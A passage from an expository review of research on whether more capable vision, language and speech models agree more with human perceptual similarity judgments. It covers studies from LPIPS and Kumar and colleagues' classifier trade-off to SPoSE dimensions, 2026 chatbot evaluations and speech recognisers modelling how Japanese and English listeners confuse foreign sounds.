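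The reported human consistency is 73.9%, but the noise ceiling is about 80%, which is what a model would score if it always gave the majority answer. If four out of five people chose the left patch, a model that also chooses it scores 0.8, whereas a typical person scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

The weights c_l can also be fitted to people's judgments. VGG has 1,472 of these weights, few enough to fit safely. Across three networks and four kinds of real image-processing output, fitting them improved 11 of 12 scores. Retraining the whole network on the same judgments worked better on the distortions used in training but worse on the real outputs.

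Among networks similar to AlexNet, those better at classifying objects also tended to match the BAPPS judgments better (a correlation of 0.64). Zhang and colleagues concluded that features that are better for recognition are also better for perceptual similarity. But in their own results VGG, a much better classifier than AlexNet, scored lower, which gives some reason to doubt that conclusion.

### Why better classifiers can be worse metrics

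The relationship reversed in later networks. In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) trained 722 networks on ImageNet and tested them on BAPPS. They varied the architecture, depth, width, training time and several other settings, and shrank the ImageNet images to 64 pixels square to match the BAPPS patches. Capability again means ImageNet accuracy, which is much lower than usual on these small images.

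With standard settings, the best network on BAPPS was ResNet-18, which scored 68.5% with an ImageNet accuracy of 52.0%. EfficientNet-B5 classified 66.3% of ImageNet images correctly but scored only 67.2% on BAPPS. A smaller network, the six-layer ResNet-6, scored 69.1% on BAPPS, slightly above AlexNet, but even shallower networks did worse on both BAPPS and ImageNet. Agreement with people rises with ImageNet accuracy up to a peak and then falls. Beyond the peak, the correlation between the two was −0.84.

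Training time has the same effect. ResNet-50 reached its best BAPPS score, 69.7%, within its first few passes through the training pictures. ResNets scored highest when they classified only 15 to 25% of the pictures correctly, and further training improved their classification but lowered their agreement with people. The networks in the 2018 study were mostly weak classifiers by later standards, which may be why Zhang and colleagues only saw agreement rise as classification improved.

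The differences between these networks are small. They all scored between 65.0% and 69.7%, far below the roughly 80% that a perfect model could reach. Replacing AlexNet with a modern classifier lowers the score by only a percentage point or two, but the pattern appears in so many settings that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

A plausible cause is that a good classifier has to give a sharp photo of a cat and a blurred one the same label, so it may learn to ignore the blur. Kumar and colleagues tested this by measuring how much farther from the original each network placed the more distorted patch than the less distorted one. But networks with low BAPPS scores did not show a smaller difference, and in ResNet-200 the difference stayed fairly constant during training while the BAPPS score fell.

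Comparing summaries of the whole patch instead of matching positions raised the best score to 70.2%, equal to an AlexNet trained directly on BAPPS judgments, but better classifiers still did worse. Neither using only each network's best layer nor removing the connections that skip layers eliminated this trade-off. Training on fewer categories narrowed the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 without closing it. Reliance on fine detail didn't explain the trade-off either, and its cause remains unknown.

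### Pictures that share a subject

Many everyday comparisons lie between the two tasks. Two photographs of a dog might differ in pose, colour or camera angle, which are larger changes than blur but don't turn the dog into something else. For *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) built a dataset of such cases called NIGHTS. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 triplets of images, each from a single prompt such as "An image of a dog". People then chose which of two images in a triplet was more like the third.

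NIGHTS contains only triplets with at least six unanimous votes. The researchers held up to ten rounds of voting, and after each round they dropped every triplet on which people had disagreed, which left 20,019. The noise ceiling is therefore close to 100%, so a score of 90% on NIGHTS can't be compared directly with 60% on THINGS, where many triplets have no clear answer. The filtering also left NIGHTS with only the easiest fifth of the original comparisons.

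In Fu and colleagues' tests, newer, larger models agreed with people more than LPIPS did. The self-supervised network DINO disagreed with people on about 10% of triplets without any fitting, and OpenCLIP, an image-text model, also beat the older metrics. Fu and colleagues did not relate agreement to ImageNet accuracy or model size, so "more capable" here means a newer kind of network trained on broader data.

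They then combined DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP into a metric called DreamSim. Training adjusted the networks so that, in each triplet, the picture people chose was closer to the reference than the other picture by at least 0.05. They used LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to an existing network, so they tuned only about 0.67% as many parameters as the networks contain. DreamSim matched people on 96.16% of the test triplets, which were new but came from the same generator. The researchers also report good results for finding similar images among real photographs.

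### Why the best layer and model change with the task

Two distorted copies of a photograph usually show the same object, so identifying the object doesn't help in choosing between them. A metric has to detect blur, noise or a shift in colour. These details hardly matter when people compare a lemon with a hammer, and a network predicts their judgments better if it represents what the objects are. A network's early layers mostly describe small image regions, while its last layers combine these descriptions into features of whole objects.

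The best layers roughly fit this account. For THINGS, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the last layers matched people best. In networks trained with the standard objective, the layer that scores the 1,000 labels usually did best before they fitted the probe, but the layer before it nearly always did better afterward. For BAPPS, Kumar and colleagues tested outputs from four stages of each ResNet, and the third did best. Matching people's judgments of distortions, even in small patches, therefore requires fairly complex features, though not the ones closest to the labels.

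This helps explain why VGG and SqueezeNet can be good for measuring distortion while CLIP is better for comparing objects. It doesn't explain Kumar's trade-off, which persisted when each network used its best layer. Agreement with people also varied by task in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a 2026 comparison of vision foundation models (large networks meant for many uses) on THINGS, NIGHTS and a third dataset called Levels. Agreement was generally lower for broad similarities between concepts than for fine visual ones, although the datasets' different noise ceilings may account for part of the gap.

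### The models of 2026

Chatbots that accept images can take the odd-one-out test in words, so researchers can test them without access to their internal representations. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave 45 models four tasks on Gestalt grouping, the way people see separate parts as belonging together. Thirty of the models answer in text, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were recent when the study appeared in August. The other 15 are image networks such as CLIP and DINOv2.

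On a task using 500 THINGS triplets, newer and larger models did not reliably match human choices more often. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, matched the human choice on 54.6% of triplets, while the later GPT-5.4 scored 39.2%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 41.3%, down from 50.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 did best, at 56.2%. Ten of the 23 commercial models beat CLIP, the best of the image networks, which scored 49.8%. None of the seven open-weight chatbots beat the 39% that always answering "1" would have scored.

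Each of these scores has a margin of error of about four points. The text models also had to read a numbered picture and follow a written instruction, so a low score may reflect trouble with the format as well as different similarity judgments. The study's 86.3% human ceiling measures how often people repeated their own choices, not how often they agreed with one another, so the scores can't be compared with the 67% ceiling used for the probes.

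The title comes from another task, in which models named objects from black silhouettes. Capability here means the share of 80 silhouettes named correctly. Ten people averaged 71.9%, and 34 of the 45 models did better. The researchers also measured error consistency (κ), which shows whether a model fails on the same pictures as people. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of pictures, even if their errors are unrelated. κ corrects for this expected agreement, so 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

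Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.489. Only four models reached that level and were also more accurate than people: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. SigLIP, an image-text network similar to CLIP, named 83.8% of the silhouettes correctly but had a κ of 0.365. CLIP was less accurate, at 75.0%, but had a higher κ of 0.453. Across all the models, the rank correlation between accuracy and κ was 0.38, so more accurate models tended to make somewhat more human-like errors, but accuracy only weakly predicted any particular model's κ. The test used only 80 pictures, so small differences in κ are unreliable.

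Models that did well on one task also did not necessarily do well on another. When the task was to pick the odd one out of three colours, DINOv2 scored highest among the image networks, at 70.0%, while CLIP scored 50.8%. The correlations between models' rankings on different tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62.

Li, Groos and Bent (November 2026), in *Aligned Machine*, showed people two pairs of items (words, photographs or a mixture) and asked which pair was more similar in meaning. Their Human-Aligned Similarity Benchmark (HASB) contains 2,875 judgments from 115 people. When comparing pairs of photographs, five image-text models agreed with the majority 58.5% to 63.5% of the time, where chance is 50%.

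These results don't show whether newer vision models have improved, because four of the five models were versions of CLIP and the other was a version of SigLIP. With only 100 photograph comparisons, each score also has a margin of error of nearly ten points, larger than the gap between the best and worst models. When exactly two people judged the same comparison, they agreed only 52.8% of the time, but most of those comparisons probably mixed words and pictures, since the photograph comparisons had about ten judgments each.

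Size may matter more for models that generate images. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) compares 25 image and video generators and 12 image encoders (networks that only produce representations) with people's judgments of how natural pictures look. In its two tests, agreement with people correlated with the logarithm of model size at 0.63 and 0.80 for generators, and at 0.38 and −0.11 for encoders. This suggests that the benefit of size depends on what a model learned to do, although judging naturalness is not the same as judging similarity.

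## Which properties of images produce the agreement, and which the disagreement?

A network may group a lemon with a banana and leave out a hammer because the first two are fruit or because they are yellow. Its odd-one-out accuracy is the same in either case. To find out which properties matter, researchers break similarity into separate dimensions, such as "food" or "yellow", and compare people's dimensions with a network's.

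### Recovering dimensions from choices

The usual method is Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE), which Zheng and colleagues used to give each THINGS object its list of 49 numbers. SPoSE starts with random lists, predicts people's choices from the dot products with the softmax, and adjusts the lists to minimize

−Σ log p(chosen pair) + λ Σ x_if, with every x_if ≥ 0

Here x_if is the value of object i on dimension f. The first sum runs over all triplets and grows when the model gives a low probability to the pair that people grouped together. The second adds up the values in all the lists, and λ sets how much that total counts.

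Without the penalty and the ban on negative values, the dimensions would have no particular meaning. Suppose an apple has the values (2, 0) and a spanner (0, 2), where the first dimension is food and the second is tools. Rotating both lists by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41) and (−1.41, 1.41). The dot products and therefore the predictions stay the same, but neither dimension now stands for food or tools. SPoSE rules out the rotated version because it contains a negative value. The rotated version would also have a larger penalty, since its absolute values add up to 5.66 instead of 4.

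Negative values would also make objects similar for lacking the same property. Since −2 × −2 equals 2 × 2, a spanner and a cloud could count as similar because neither is food. With non-negative values, each shared property can only add to similarity, and a zero means the property plays no part. The penalty makes zeros common because it increases at the same rate however small the value is, so a value that barely improves the predictions falls to zero. Each object ends up with a few properties, and people can usually name a dimension by looking at the photographs that score highest on it.

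SPoSE's results vary somewhat with the random starting values. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, made them more reproducible with a Bayesian version, which estimates a mean and a spread for each value instead of a single number. VICE begins with the assumption that each value comes either from a narrow peak at zero or from a much wider bell curve. For n choices, it minimizes

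(1/n) E[log q(W) − log p(W)] − (1/n) Σ E[log p(chosen pair | W)]

W is the table of all the values, p(W) is the starting assumption, q(W) is the current estimate, and E is an average over that estimate. The first part penalizes departures from the starting assumption and counts for less as the number of choices grows. The spreads also help decide how many dimensions to keep, because VICE can drop any dimension on which too few objects have values reliably above zero.

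The number of dimensions depends on the method and the pictures, so it is not a fixed fact about the mind. SPoSE finds 66 dimensions in the larger THINGS collection and predicts 64.12% of new choices. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) reports a method that predicts 63.97% with only 35. For 600 photographs of materials, *Core dimensions of human material perception* lists 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive".

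In *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions*, 21 new participants rated videos on 28 dimensions that SPoSE had found, guided only by example videos. Similarities computed from their ratings correlated at 0.78 with similarities computed from SPoSE's values. People can therefore recognize the dimensions without being told what they are. The dimensions also predict people's choices, but neither result proves that people use them when choosing.

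### A network as a participant

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, gave VGG-16 the odd-one-out task on 20 million random triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs, 13 of each THINGS object. The dot products of the network's last hidden layer determined its choices. VICE reduced these choices to 70 dimensions and 4.7 million human choices to 68. The dimensions captured 84% of the variance in the network's similarities and 91% of the explainable variance in people's.

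Two experts then sorted the dimensions into semantic (what the object is), visual (how it looks), mixed and unclear, without knowing which came from people. They agreed 82% of the time, and a third rater settled the rest. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, while more of the network's were visual or mixed. ResNet-50, DenseNet, Barlow Twins and CLIP showed the same visual bias, though CLIP's was smaller. Within VGG-16, the bias was strongest in the early layers and weakest in the last hidden layer, which also matched people best.

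The experts worked in the researchers' own laboratory, so the team checked the experts' ratings with word vectors learned only from text. These vectors should predict semantic dimensions much better than visual ones. The vectors separated the two kinds of human dimension with up to 90% accuracy, which suggests that the ratings weren't arbitrary.

The visual bias might have arisen because people were told to judge the object, whereas the network processes the whole photograph. The researchers tested this by giving 300 triplets to two new groups, one told to focus on the object and the other on the whole image. The two groups' choices correlated at 0.872, almost the same as the consistency within the object group (0.874), so the wording of the instructions is unlikely to explain the bias.

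### An animal dimension that includes cages

The similarity matrices of people and VGG-16 correlated at 0.55. When Mahner and colleagues paired each human dimension with the most similar network dimension, the best pair correlated at 0.80, and the correlations for the rest declined gradually. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of the overall agreement, so the agreement did not come from just a few good matches.

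Even the most closely matched human and network dimensions differed in which objects scored highly. Both people and VGG-16 had an animal dimension, but some animals that scored highly on the human one scored very low on the network's. Cages, mesh and some natural objects scored highly on the network's dimension although they aren't animals, plausibly because animals in photographs are often behind bars or wire, so mesh helps a classifier identify them. The study didn't test this explanation. The network's "string" dimension also included objects that weren't string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

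Common tools for interpreting networks had not revealed these differences. The researchers made heatmaps of the image regions that drove each dimension, generated new pictures that scored as highly as possible on it, and edited photographs, for instance by turning a white toilet black. The results largely fitted the names that people had given the dimensions. But the pictures that score highest on an "animal" dimension can nearly all show animals even if pictures of cages also score fairly highly. The researchers saw the mismatch only when they compared the network's values with people's for the same objects.

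### The same choice for different reasons

People and a network can also pick the same odd one out by relying on different dimensions. The researchers measured how much each dimension mattered to a choice by removing that dimension, recomputing the softmax and recording how much the probability of that choice changed.

In an invented example with the lemon, the banana and the hammer, "food" adds 2 to the similarity of the lemon and the banana for people, "yellow" adds 1, and the other two pairs have similarity 0. The probability that people group the fruits is then e³/(e³ + 2), or 0.91. It falls to 0.79 without "yellow" and to 0.58 without "food", so "food" matters more. A network in which "food" adds 1 and "yellow" adds 2 would group the fruits with the same probability, but "yellow" would matter more.

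Across 10 million triplets, the most important dimension was usually semantic for people, and more often visual or mixed for VGG-16. The contrast was stronger than in a simple count of dimensions, and in a sizable share of triplets, the same choice rested on very different dimensions. Odd-one-out accuracy counts all of these as agreement. (Whether shared choices imply shared processing is a separate question, taken up later.)

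If people rely on meaning when they can, visual features should predict their judgments better when images have no recognizable meaning. *Using drawings and deep neural networks to characterize the building blocks* supports this with line drawings. Category dominated people's judgments of sketches of recognizable objects, and the features of five networks explained little more. For abstract drawings, the network features explained a significant part of the judgments that category did not.

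### Predicting the human dimensions from network features

Reweighting a network's features brings its similarities closer to people's. The features may also predict the human dimensions themselves, and *A high-throughput approach for the efficient prediction of perceived similarity* (Kaniuth, Mahner and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 53 networks. The researchers fitted a ridge regression from each network's features to each of the 49 SPoSE dimensions. The regressions predict a new photograph's 49 values, and the softmax turns those values into similarities.

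Networks predicted people's similarity judgments well for varied objects. On two sets of 48 new photographs, one of which showed kinds of objects not in THINGS, the best single network's similarities correlated with people's at up to 0.858. An average of eight networks reached 0.898. On three older sets of mixed objects, whose similarities came from arrangement or rating tasks, the best correlations were 0.809 for a single network and 0.843 for an average of eight. The most accurate networks on the THINGS objects were all versions of CLIP.

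The researchers also asked people to rate the two sets of 48 photographs on the same dimensions. Similarities based on these ratings correlated with the odd-one-out judgments at 0.804 and 0.838, about as well as those from a single CLIP network (0.811 and 0.848). Adding the human ratings to the eight-network average raised its scores by less than 0.02, which could be due to chance. For varied objects, then, good networks contain nearly all the information that people can report about these dimensions.

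The method did much worse on Peterson's single-category image sets, such as animals or furniture, where no correlation exceeded 0.541. Simply comparing raw features usually worked better. The linear transformation fitted to the THINGS choices had the same weakness. One of the study's public reviewers was impressed by the predictions but doubted that the approach would reveal much new about mental representations.

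### Dimensions that many networks share

VGG-16's visual dimensions might be peculiar to that network or common to most networks. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) looked for recurring dimensions in 162 models, using 22,248 THINGS photographs. For each model, the researchers computed a similarity matrix S and approximated it as closely as possible by WWᵀ, where W is a table with 50 columns of non-negative values. Each column is a dimension. They matched every model's dimensions one to one with those of every other model and gave each dimension a universality score, which is its average squared cosine with its matches, corrected for chance.

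A dimension that appeared identically in every model would score 1. The highest score was 0.54, while repeated runs of the method on the same model typically reached 0.84, so the networks' dimensions overlap considerably but are far from identical.

The most universal dimensions were much easier to understand than the least universal. Online raters looked at the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% were semantic or mixed. These dimensions also mainly separated one kind of object from another, while the least universal varied mostly between photographs of the same kind of object.

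Models with more universal dimensions agreed with people's odd-one-out choices more often (a correlation of 0.76). When the researchers split each model's dimensions in half, the more universal half predicted 42% of human choices and the less universal half predicted 37%, where chance is 33%. The less universal dimensions therefore help little in predicting people's choices, but they contribute about as much to a model's own similarities as the more universal ones do. This could account for a large part of the disagreement in raw scores, although 42% is well below the roughly 50% that the full features of many networks reach.

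Universality had almost no correlation with ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) or the number of parameters (0.08). Architecture and the amount of training data also made no reliable difference. In one family of 25 ResNet-50 networks, those trained to recognize objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise, but all 25 had low universality compared with the other models.

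### Readable features and broad similarity

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* also finds a link between readability and agreement with people. It compares DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP with two vision transformers trained on labels. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a representation as thousands of features, with only a few active at once. Participants studied pictures in which a feature was active. Some then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new picture, and others described it in words. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people.

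Neither measure of readability rose with performance on standard benchmarks. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the larger label-trained transformer scored 86 and DINOv2 scored 71, although DINOv2 has higher ImageNet accuracy. Models that agreed more with people on the broad similarities in THINGS did score higher on both measures, with rank correlations of 0.84 for clicking and 0.85 for how well the descriptions fitted the pictures. Neither measure was significantly correlated with agreement on the finer comparisons in NIGHTS (−0.41 and −0.47).

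Six models are very few for such conclusions. With the test used here, a rank correlation across six models has to reach about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The study calculated more than two dozen such correlations, so one or two would be likely to reach significance by chance. A second measure of broad similarity, from the Levels dataset, had a correlation of 0.71 with clicking, which was not significant. The sample is also too small to show that benchmark performance is irrelevant. The correlation between the fit of the descriptions and performance at segmentation (dividing a picture into labelled regions) was −0.77, which would be strong if it were real.

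How concentrated the features were in small parts of the picture predicted readability even better than broad similarity did, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.99. Models that agree with people on THINGS may therefore be more readable partly because their features are more local. The results from 162 models make a connection between readability and agreement more credible, but they don't show which property is responsible.

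### Does language supply what is missing?

Vision networks give too little weight to meaning, and text contains a lot of information about what things are and what people use them for. In *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2022) found that written descriptions of pictures predicted similarity judgments on six image sets better than earlier image-based methods.

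Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, compared people's dimensions with those of two chatbots that are now several generations old. They gave each chatbot 4.7 million THINGS triplets, presenting the objects to ChatGPT-3.5 as names and definitions and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as photographs. They then used SPoSE to extract 66 dimensions from each chatbot's choices, to match the number for people.

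Humans, ChatGPT and Gemini all had dimensions for animals, food and technology, and all three shared 38 of the 66 dimensions. The threshold for "shared" was a correlation of only 0.2. At a stricter threshold of 0.4, Gemini had 42 dimensions with a human counterpart and ChatGPT had 31.

Both chatbots had more semantic dimensions than people and fewer visual ones, the opposite of VGG-16. ChatGPT had none for colour or shape. Gemini had some for shape and texture but, like ChatGPT, lacked human dimensions such as "red" and "black". The chatbots also divided objects more finely by meaning, into categories such as frozen treats and hot drinks. An object's 7 to 13 most important dimensions predicted people's choices almost as well as all 66 did, while 3 to 8 were enough for ChatGPT's.

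ChatGPT's semantic bias probably comes partly from the test, which gave it dictionary definitions instead of photographs. A definition of a fire engine need not mention that the one in the photograph is red. Du and colleagues report that descriptions of the photographs brought the language model's judgments closer to people's. This doesn't explain the same bias in Gemini, which was given the photographs.

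They also found that the similarities implied by a model's answers can differ from those implied by its internal representations. For Qwen2-VL, an open-weight model that accepts images, similarities based on its odd-one-out answers correlated with people's at 0.70, but those based on distances between its representations correlated at only 0.42. For the text-only Llama 3.1, the two correlations were about equal (0.51 and 0.49). A chatbot's score on the odd-one-out task therefore does not directly measure how its representations are organized.

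A more controlled test keeps the network the same and changes only what it learns to predict. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of one image network on the same photographs, one to predict category labels and the other to predict a language model's embedding of a caption. They compared both versions with the judgments of 63 people, who arranged 100 photographs of scenes by similarity and, in another session, arranged captions of the same scenes.

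People's average arrangements of pictures and captions correlated at 0.781, so short descriptions preserve much of what people use to compare scenes. From the fourth layer onward, the caption-trained network matched both arrangements better than the label-trained version did. It also did better than AlexNet and DINOv2.

The comparison is good evidence that the training target matters, but not that language itself is the cause. A caption embedding contains much more information about a scene than a list of categories does, and an equally detailed target that didn't involve language might work as well. The choice of scenes may also have helped the caption-trained network, because the 100 photographs were selected to maximize the variety of their caption embeddings. The researchers weighted the participants' arrangements to fit each network's similarities before testing the match on other scenes,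 so the scores don't show how well the networks would predict an ordinary person's judgments. Individuals differed widely, and one person's picture arrangement correlated with another's caption arrangement at only 0.161 on average.

Captions also leave out some of what people see. The caption-trained network matched the picture arrangements better than the caption embeddings it had learned to predict did, but it matched the caption arrangements no better than they did. Simkova and colleagues suggest that the network keeps some visual detail that people use when they compare pictures but can't get from a caption.

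## Can a speech recogniser predict which foreign sounds listeners confuse?

How alike two speech sounds seem depends partly on the listener's first language. Researchers can therefore test speech models in a way that the picture studies don't allow. A model trained on Japanese should make the same mistakes as Japanese listeners, and it should differ from a model trained on English where Japanese listeners differ from English listeners.

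### Two well-known confusions

Japanese has no equivalent of the English contrast between /r/ and /l/, and Japanese adults often confuse "right" and "light". In *An effect of linguistic experience*, Miyawaki, Jenkins and colleagues (1975) tested 21 Japanese and 39 American adults on 13 synthetic syllables. Varying the third formant, one of the frequency bands that the vocal tract amplifies, was enough to make the Americans hear some syllables as "ra" and others as "la". The Japanese listeners found the difference much harder to hear.

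English speakers have a similar problem with Japanese vowel length. In Japanese, "i" means "stomach" and "ii", with a longer vowel, means "good", but in most kinds of English, stretching a vowel doesn't change the word. *Australian English listeners' perception of Japanese vowel length reveals underlying phonological knowledge* (Yazawa, Whang and Escudero, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which Americans chose the English vowel closest to each Japanese one. They chose the vowel in "heed" for 99% of the long /ii/ sounds and 95% of the short /i/ sounds. In another experiment, Americans identified vowel length correctly only 39% of the time before training.

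Telling two words apart is easier than labelling one. *Perception of Japanese Temporally-cued Contrasts by American English Listeners* (Hisagi and Strange, 2011) found that Americans who knew no Japanese could discriminate length contrasts well above chance, though they did worse when nobody had told them what to listen for. The difficulty also depends on the listener's variety of English. Australian English does use length to distinguish some vowels, and Yazawa and colleagues found that the 20 Australians they tested tended to match long Japanese vowels to long English ones and short to short. The recognisers described below were trained on American English.

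### Foreign sounds and native categories

People can sometimes discriminate foreign sounds that their own language doesn't distinguish. English speakers, for example, easily tell Zulu clicks apart, although English has no clicks. Catherine Best's Perceptual Assimilation Model explains this by how listeners map each foreign phone onto their native categories, a process she calls assimilation. A contrast should be easy if listeners map the two phones to different categories, and hard if both phones are equally good examples of one category. If one is a good example and the other an odd one, the difficulty should fall in between. A phone that resembles no native category is also easy to tell from one that does.

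*Discrimination of Multiple Coronal Stop Contrasts in Wubuy (Australia)* tested this with an Australian language that has four consonants made with the front part of the tongue. English listeners were expected to hear one as belonging to a different category from the other three, and they told it apart well. They had more trouble telling the other three from each other, since all three should sound like good or odd versions of English /t/.

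James Flege's Speech Learning Model mainly concerns second-language learners. Learners who treat a foreign phone as equivalent to a native one have little reason to form a new category for it. As *High variability phonetic training in adaptive adverse conditions* summarizes the theory, difficulty telling the sounds apart prevents learners from forming the right categories, so the confusion can persist.

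Both theories apply to whole vowels and consonants. On a rival view, listeners use individual features, such as length, throughout their sound system. The Australian results fit this view better, because listeners used duration even for Japanese vowels whose closest English counterparts also differ in quality.

Schatz, Bach and Dupoux (2018), in *Evaluating automatic speech recognition systems as quantitative models*, point out that the main theories don't specify how listeners map foreign sounds onto the sounds of their own language, so the theories can't predict an error rate for a new pair of sounds. A list of each language's phones isn't enough either, because how easily Americans distinguish the French vowels in "tout" and "tu" depends on the neighbouring sounds. The researchers therefore used a speech recogniser, which has to map any sound it receives onto the phones of its training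 language.

### Turning a recogniser into a listener

The researchers train a recogniser on transcribed speech in its "native" language, then play it recordings in a foreign one. Every 10 milliseconds, the recogniser gives a probability for each native phone. This sequence of probability vectors, called a posteriorgram, represents the recording. A consonant lasting a tenth of a second becomes about ten vectors.

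To compare two vectors P and Q, the researchers use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i and q_i are the probabilities of native phone i in the vectors P and Q. The divergence is zero if the vectors are identical, and it is large when a phone has a high probability in P but a probability near zero in Q.

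Suppose that in an ABX triplet, A and X are two recordings of English /r/ and B is a recording of /l/. Each recording is one slice long, and each recogniser has only two categories. The English-trained recogniser has /r/ and /l/, and the Japanese-trained one has Japanese /r/ and /w/.

| Recogniser | A | X | B | Divergence of A from X | Divergence of B from X | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
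| English-trained | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.04 | 1.15 | A, correct |
| Japanese-trained | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.62, 0.38) | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.014 | 0.001 | B, wrong |

The first divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. The Japanese-trained recogniser assigns most of the probability to Japanese /r/ for all three recordings. The small remaining differences come as much from the particular recordings as from the consonants, and in this triplet they make X look more like B. Schatz and colleagues used a symmetric version of the divergence, which combines D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) and gives the same choices here.

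Real recordings have many slices and differ in length, so the researchers align them by dynamic time warping. This procedure matches the slices of two recordings in order, allowing one slice to match several, and chooses the alignment with the smallest total divergence. If one recording of "ra" has the slices r, a, a and a slower one has r, r, a, a, a, it matches the single r to both r's and the two a's to the three a's. Comparing the slices one by one would match the first recording's second slice, an "a", to an "r".

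The ABX error rate is the share of wrong choices, and guessing gives a rate of 0.5. The researchers used only triplets in which one speaker produced all three sounds between the same neighbouring phones, then averaged the error rates over speakers and contexts. If the error rate for a contrast is much higher with a Japanese-trained recogniser than with an English-trained one, the method predicts that Japanese listeners will find the contrast harder to hear than English listeners will.

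### The first test, with hidden Markov models

Schatz and colleagues trained five recognisers, each on a different collection of speech. Two collections were in American English, and the others were in Japanese, Mandarin and Vietnamese. The recognisers were hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a series of unobserved states, such as the start, middle and end of a phone. Each state tends to produce certain sounds. The technology was already old in 2018, but neural recognisers typically needed hundreds of hours of training speech, and most of the collections had only 15 to 30.

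The researchers included two English collections because a recogniser can fail on a recording for reasons unrelated to language, such as a different microphone or more casual speech. One collection contained people reading from the Wall Street Journal, and the other, Buckeye, contained spontaneous conversation. If a recogniser trained on Buckeye performs better on the Wall Street Journal recordings than a Japanese-trained one does, the recording conditions are an unlikely explanation, because neither recogniser was trained under those conditions.

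The English-trained recognisers discriminated English consonants better than those trained on other languages, even on recordings from the other English collection. The researchers also ran the ABX test on the recognisers' input, a set of 48 acoustic measurements per slice that isn't tuned to any language. Discrimination was only moderately better with the English-trained recognisers than with this input alone, and much worse with the foreign ones. So the differences between English consonants were present in the sound, but the foreign recognisers lost them when converting it to their own phones. This is close to what Best and Flege propose for people.

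Listeners with the same native language also tend to confuse the same foreign sounds. Likewise, the error patterns of the two English-trained recognisers were more similar to each other than to those of the other recognisers. But the comparison did not include human listeners, and even the least similar patterns had a cosine similarity of 0.85.

The researchers then tested /r/ and /l/ directly. The Japanese-trained recogniser made far more errors on this contrast than either English-trained one. To check whether it was just worse at English in general, they also tested /w/ and the first sound of "yes", which have clear counterparts in Japanese, and averaged the results over all English consonants. The Japanese-trained recogniser did somewhat worse on these too, but the increase in errors was much larger for /r/ and /l/. Schatz and colleagues called the results a proof of concept and did not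 claim that their recognisers were especially good models of listeners.

### Neural recognisers and vowel length

In *Neural network vs. HMM speech recognition systems*, Schatz and Feldman (2018) asked whether more accurate recognisers would predict listeners' confusions better. They trained a hidden Markov system and a neural one on each of four collections of recorded speech, two in each language. The two collections of read speech had the same number of speakers and nearly the same number of hours, and so did the two collections of spontaneous speech. This removed a weakness of the first study, where the newspaper collection was more than nine times the size of the Japanese one.

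The word error rate is roughly the share of words that a recogniser gets wrong.

| Training speech | Hours | Word error rate, hidden Markov | Word error rate, neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, read | 19.5 | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| Japanese, read | 19.6 | 23.2% | 19.8% |
| English, spontaneous | 9.2 | 63.4% | 58.5% |
| Japanese, spontaneous | 9.2 | 39.1% | 33.6% |

Both kinds of system predicted Japanese listeners' difficulty with /r/ and /l/. Every Japanese-trained recogniser made many more errors on the contrast than every English-trained one, and their disadvantage was again much smaller for the same controls.

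The two kinds of recogniser differed on vowel length. Vowel length is a demanding test for this method because time warping can stretch a short vowel to match a long one. If a recogniser gave the same probabilities to every slice of both vowels, the distance between them would be zero, so it can tell them apart only if it has learned to give long and short vowels different probabilities. Hidden Markov models are poorly suited to this because, in their standard form, the chance of leaving a state is the same at every step, however long the sound has already lasted.

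The Japanese-trained hidden Markov systems had a clear advantage on vowel length in only one of four tests, in which the system was trained and tested on read speech from the same collection. The advantage disappeared on spontaneous Japanese. The system had apparently learned something about that collection of read speech, but Schatz and Feldman would have concluded that it had learned about Japanese vowels if they had run only the first test.

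In both collections, the two Japanese-trained neural systems were much better at distinguishing vowel length than the two English-trained ones. The English-trained ones remained poor at it, so the neural networks' advantage in handling duration depended on Japanese training. On contrasts between different vowels, such as short /i/ and short /a/, Japanese training helped both the neural and the hidden Markov systems, so the hidden Markov systems' failure was specific to length.

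### Are better recognisers better models of people?

Schatz and Feldman conclude that neural networks are better both at recognizing speech and at predicting how people perceive foreign sounds. They present this as another example of a link researchers have often observed between performance and similarity to humans.

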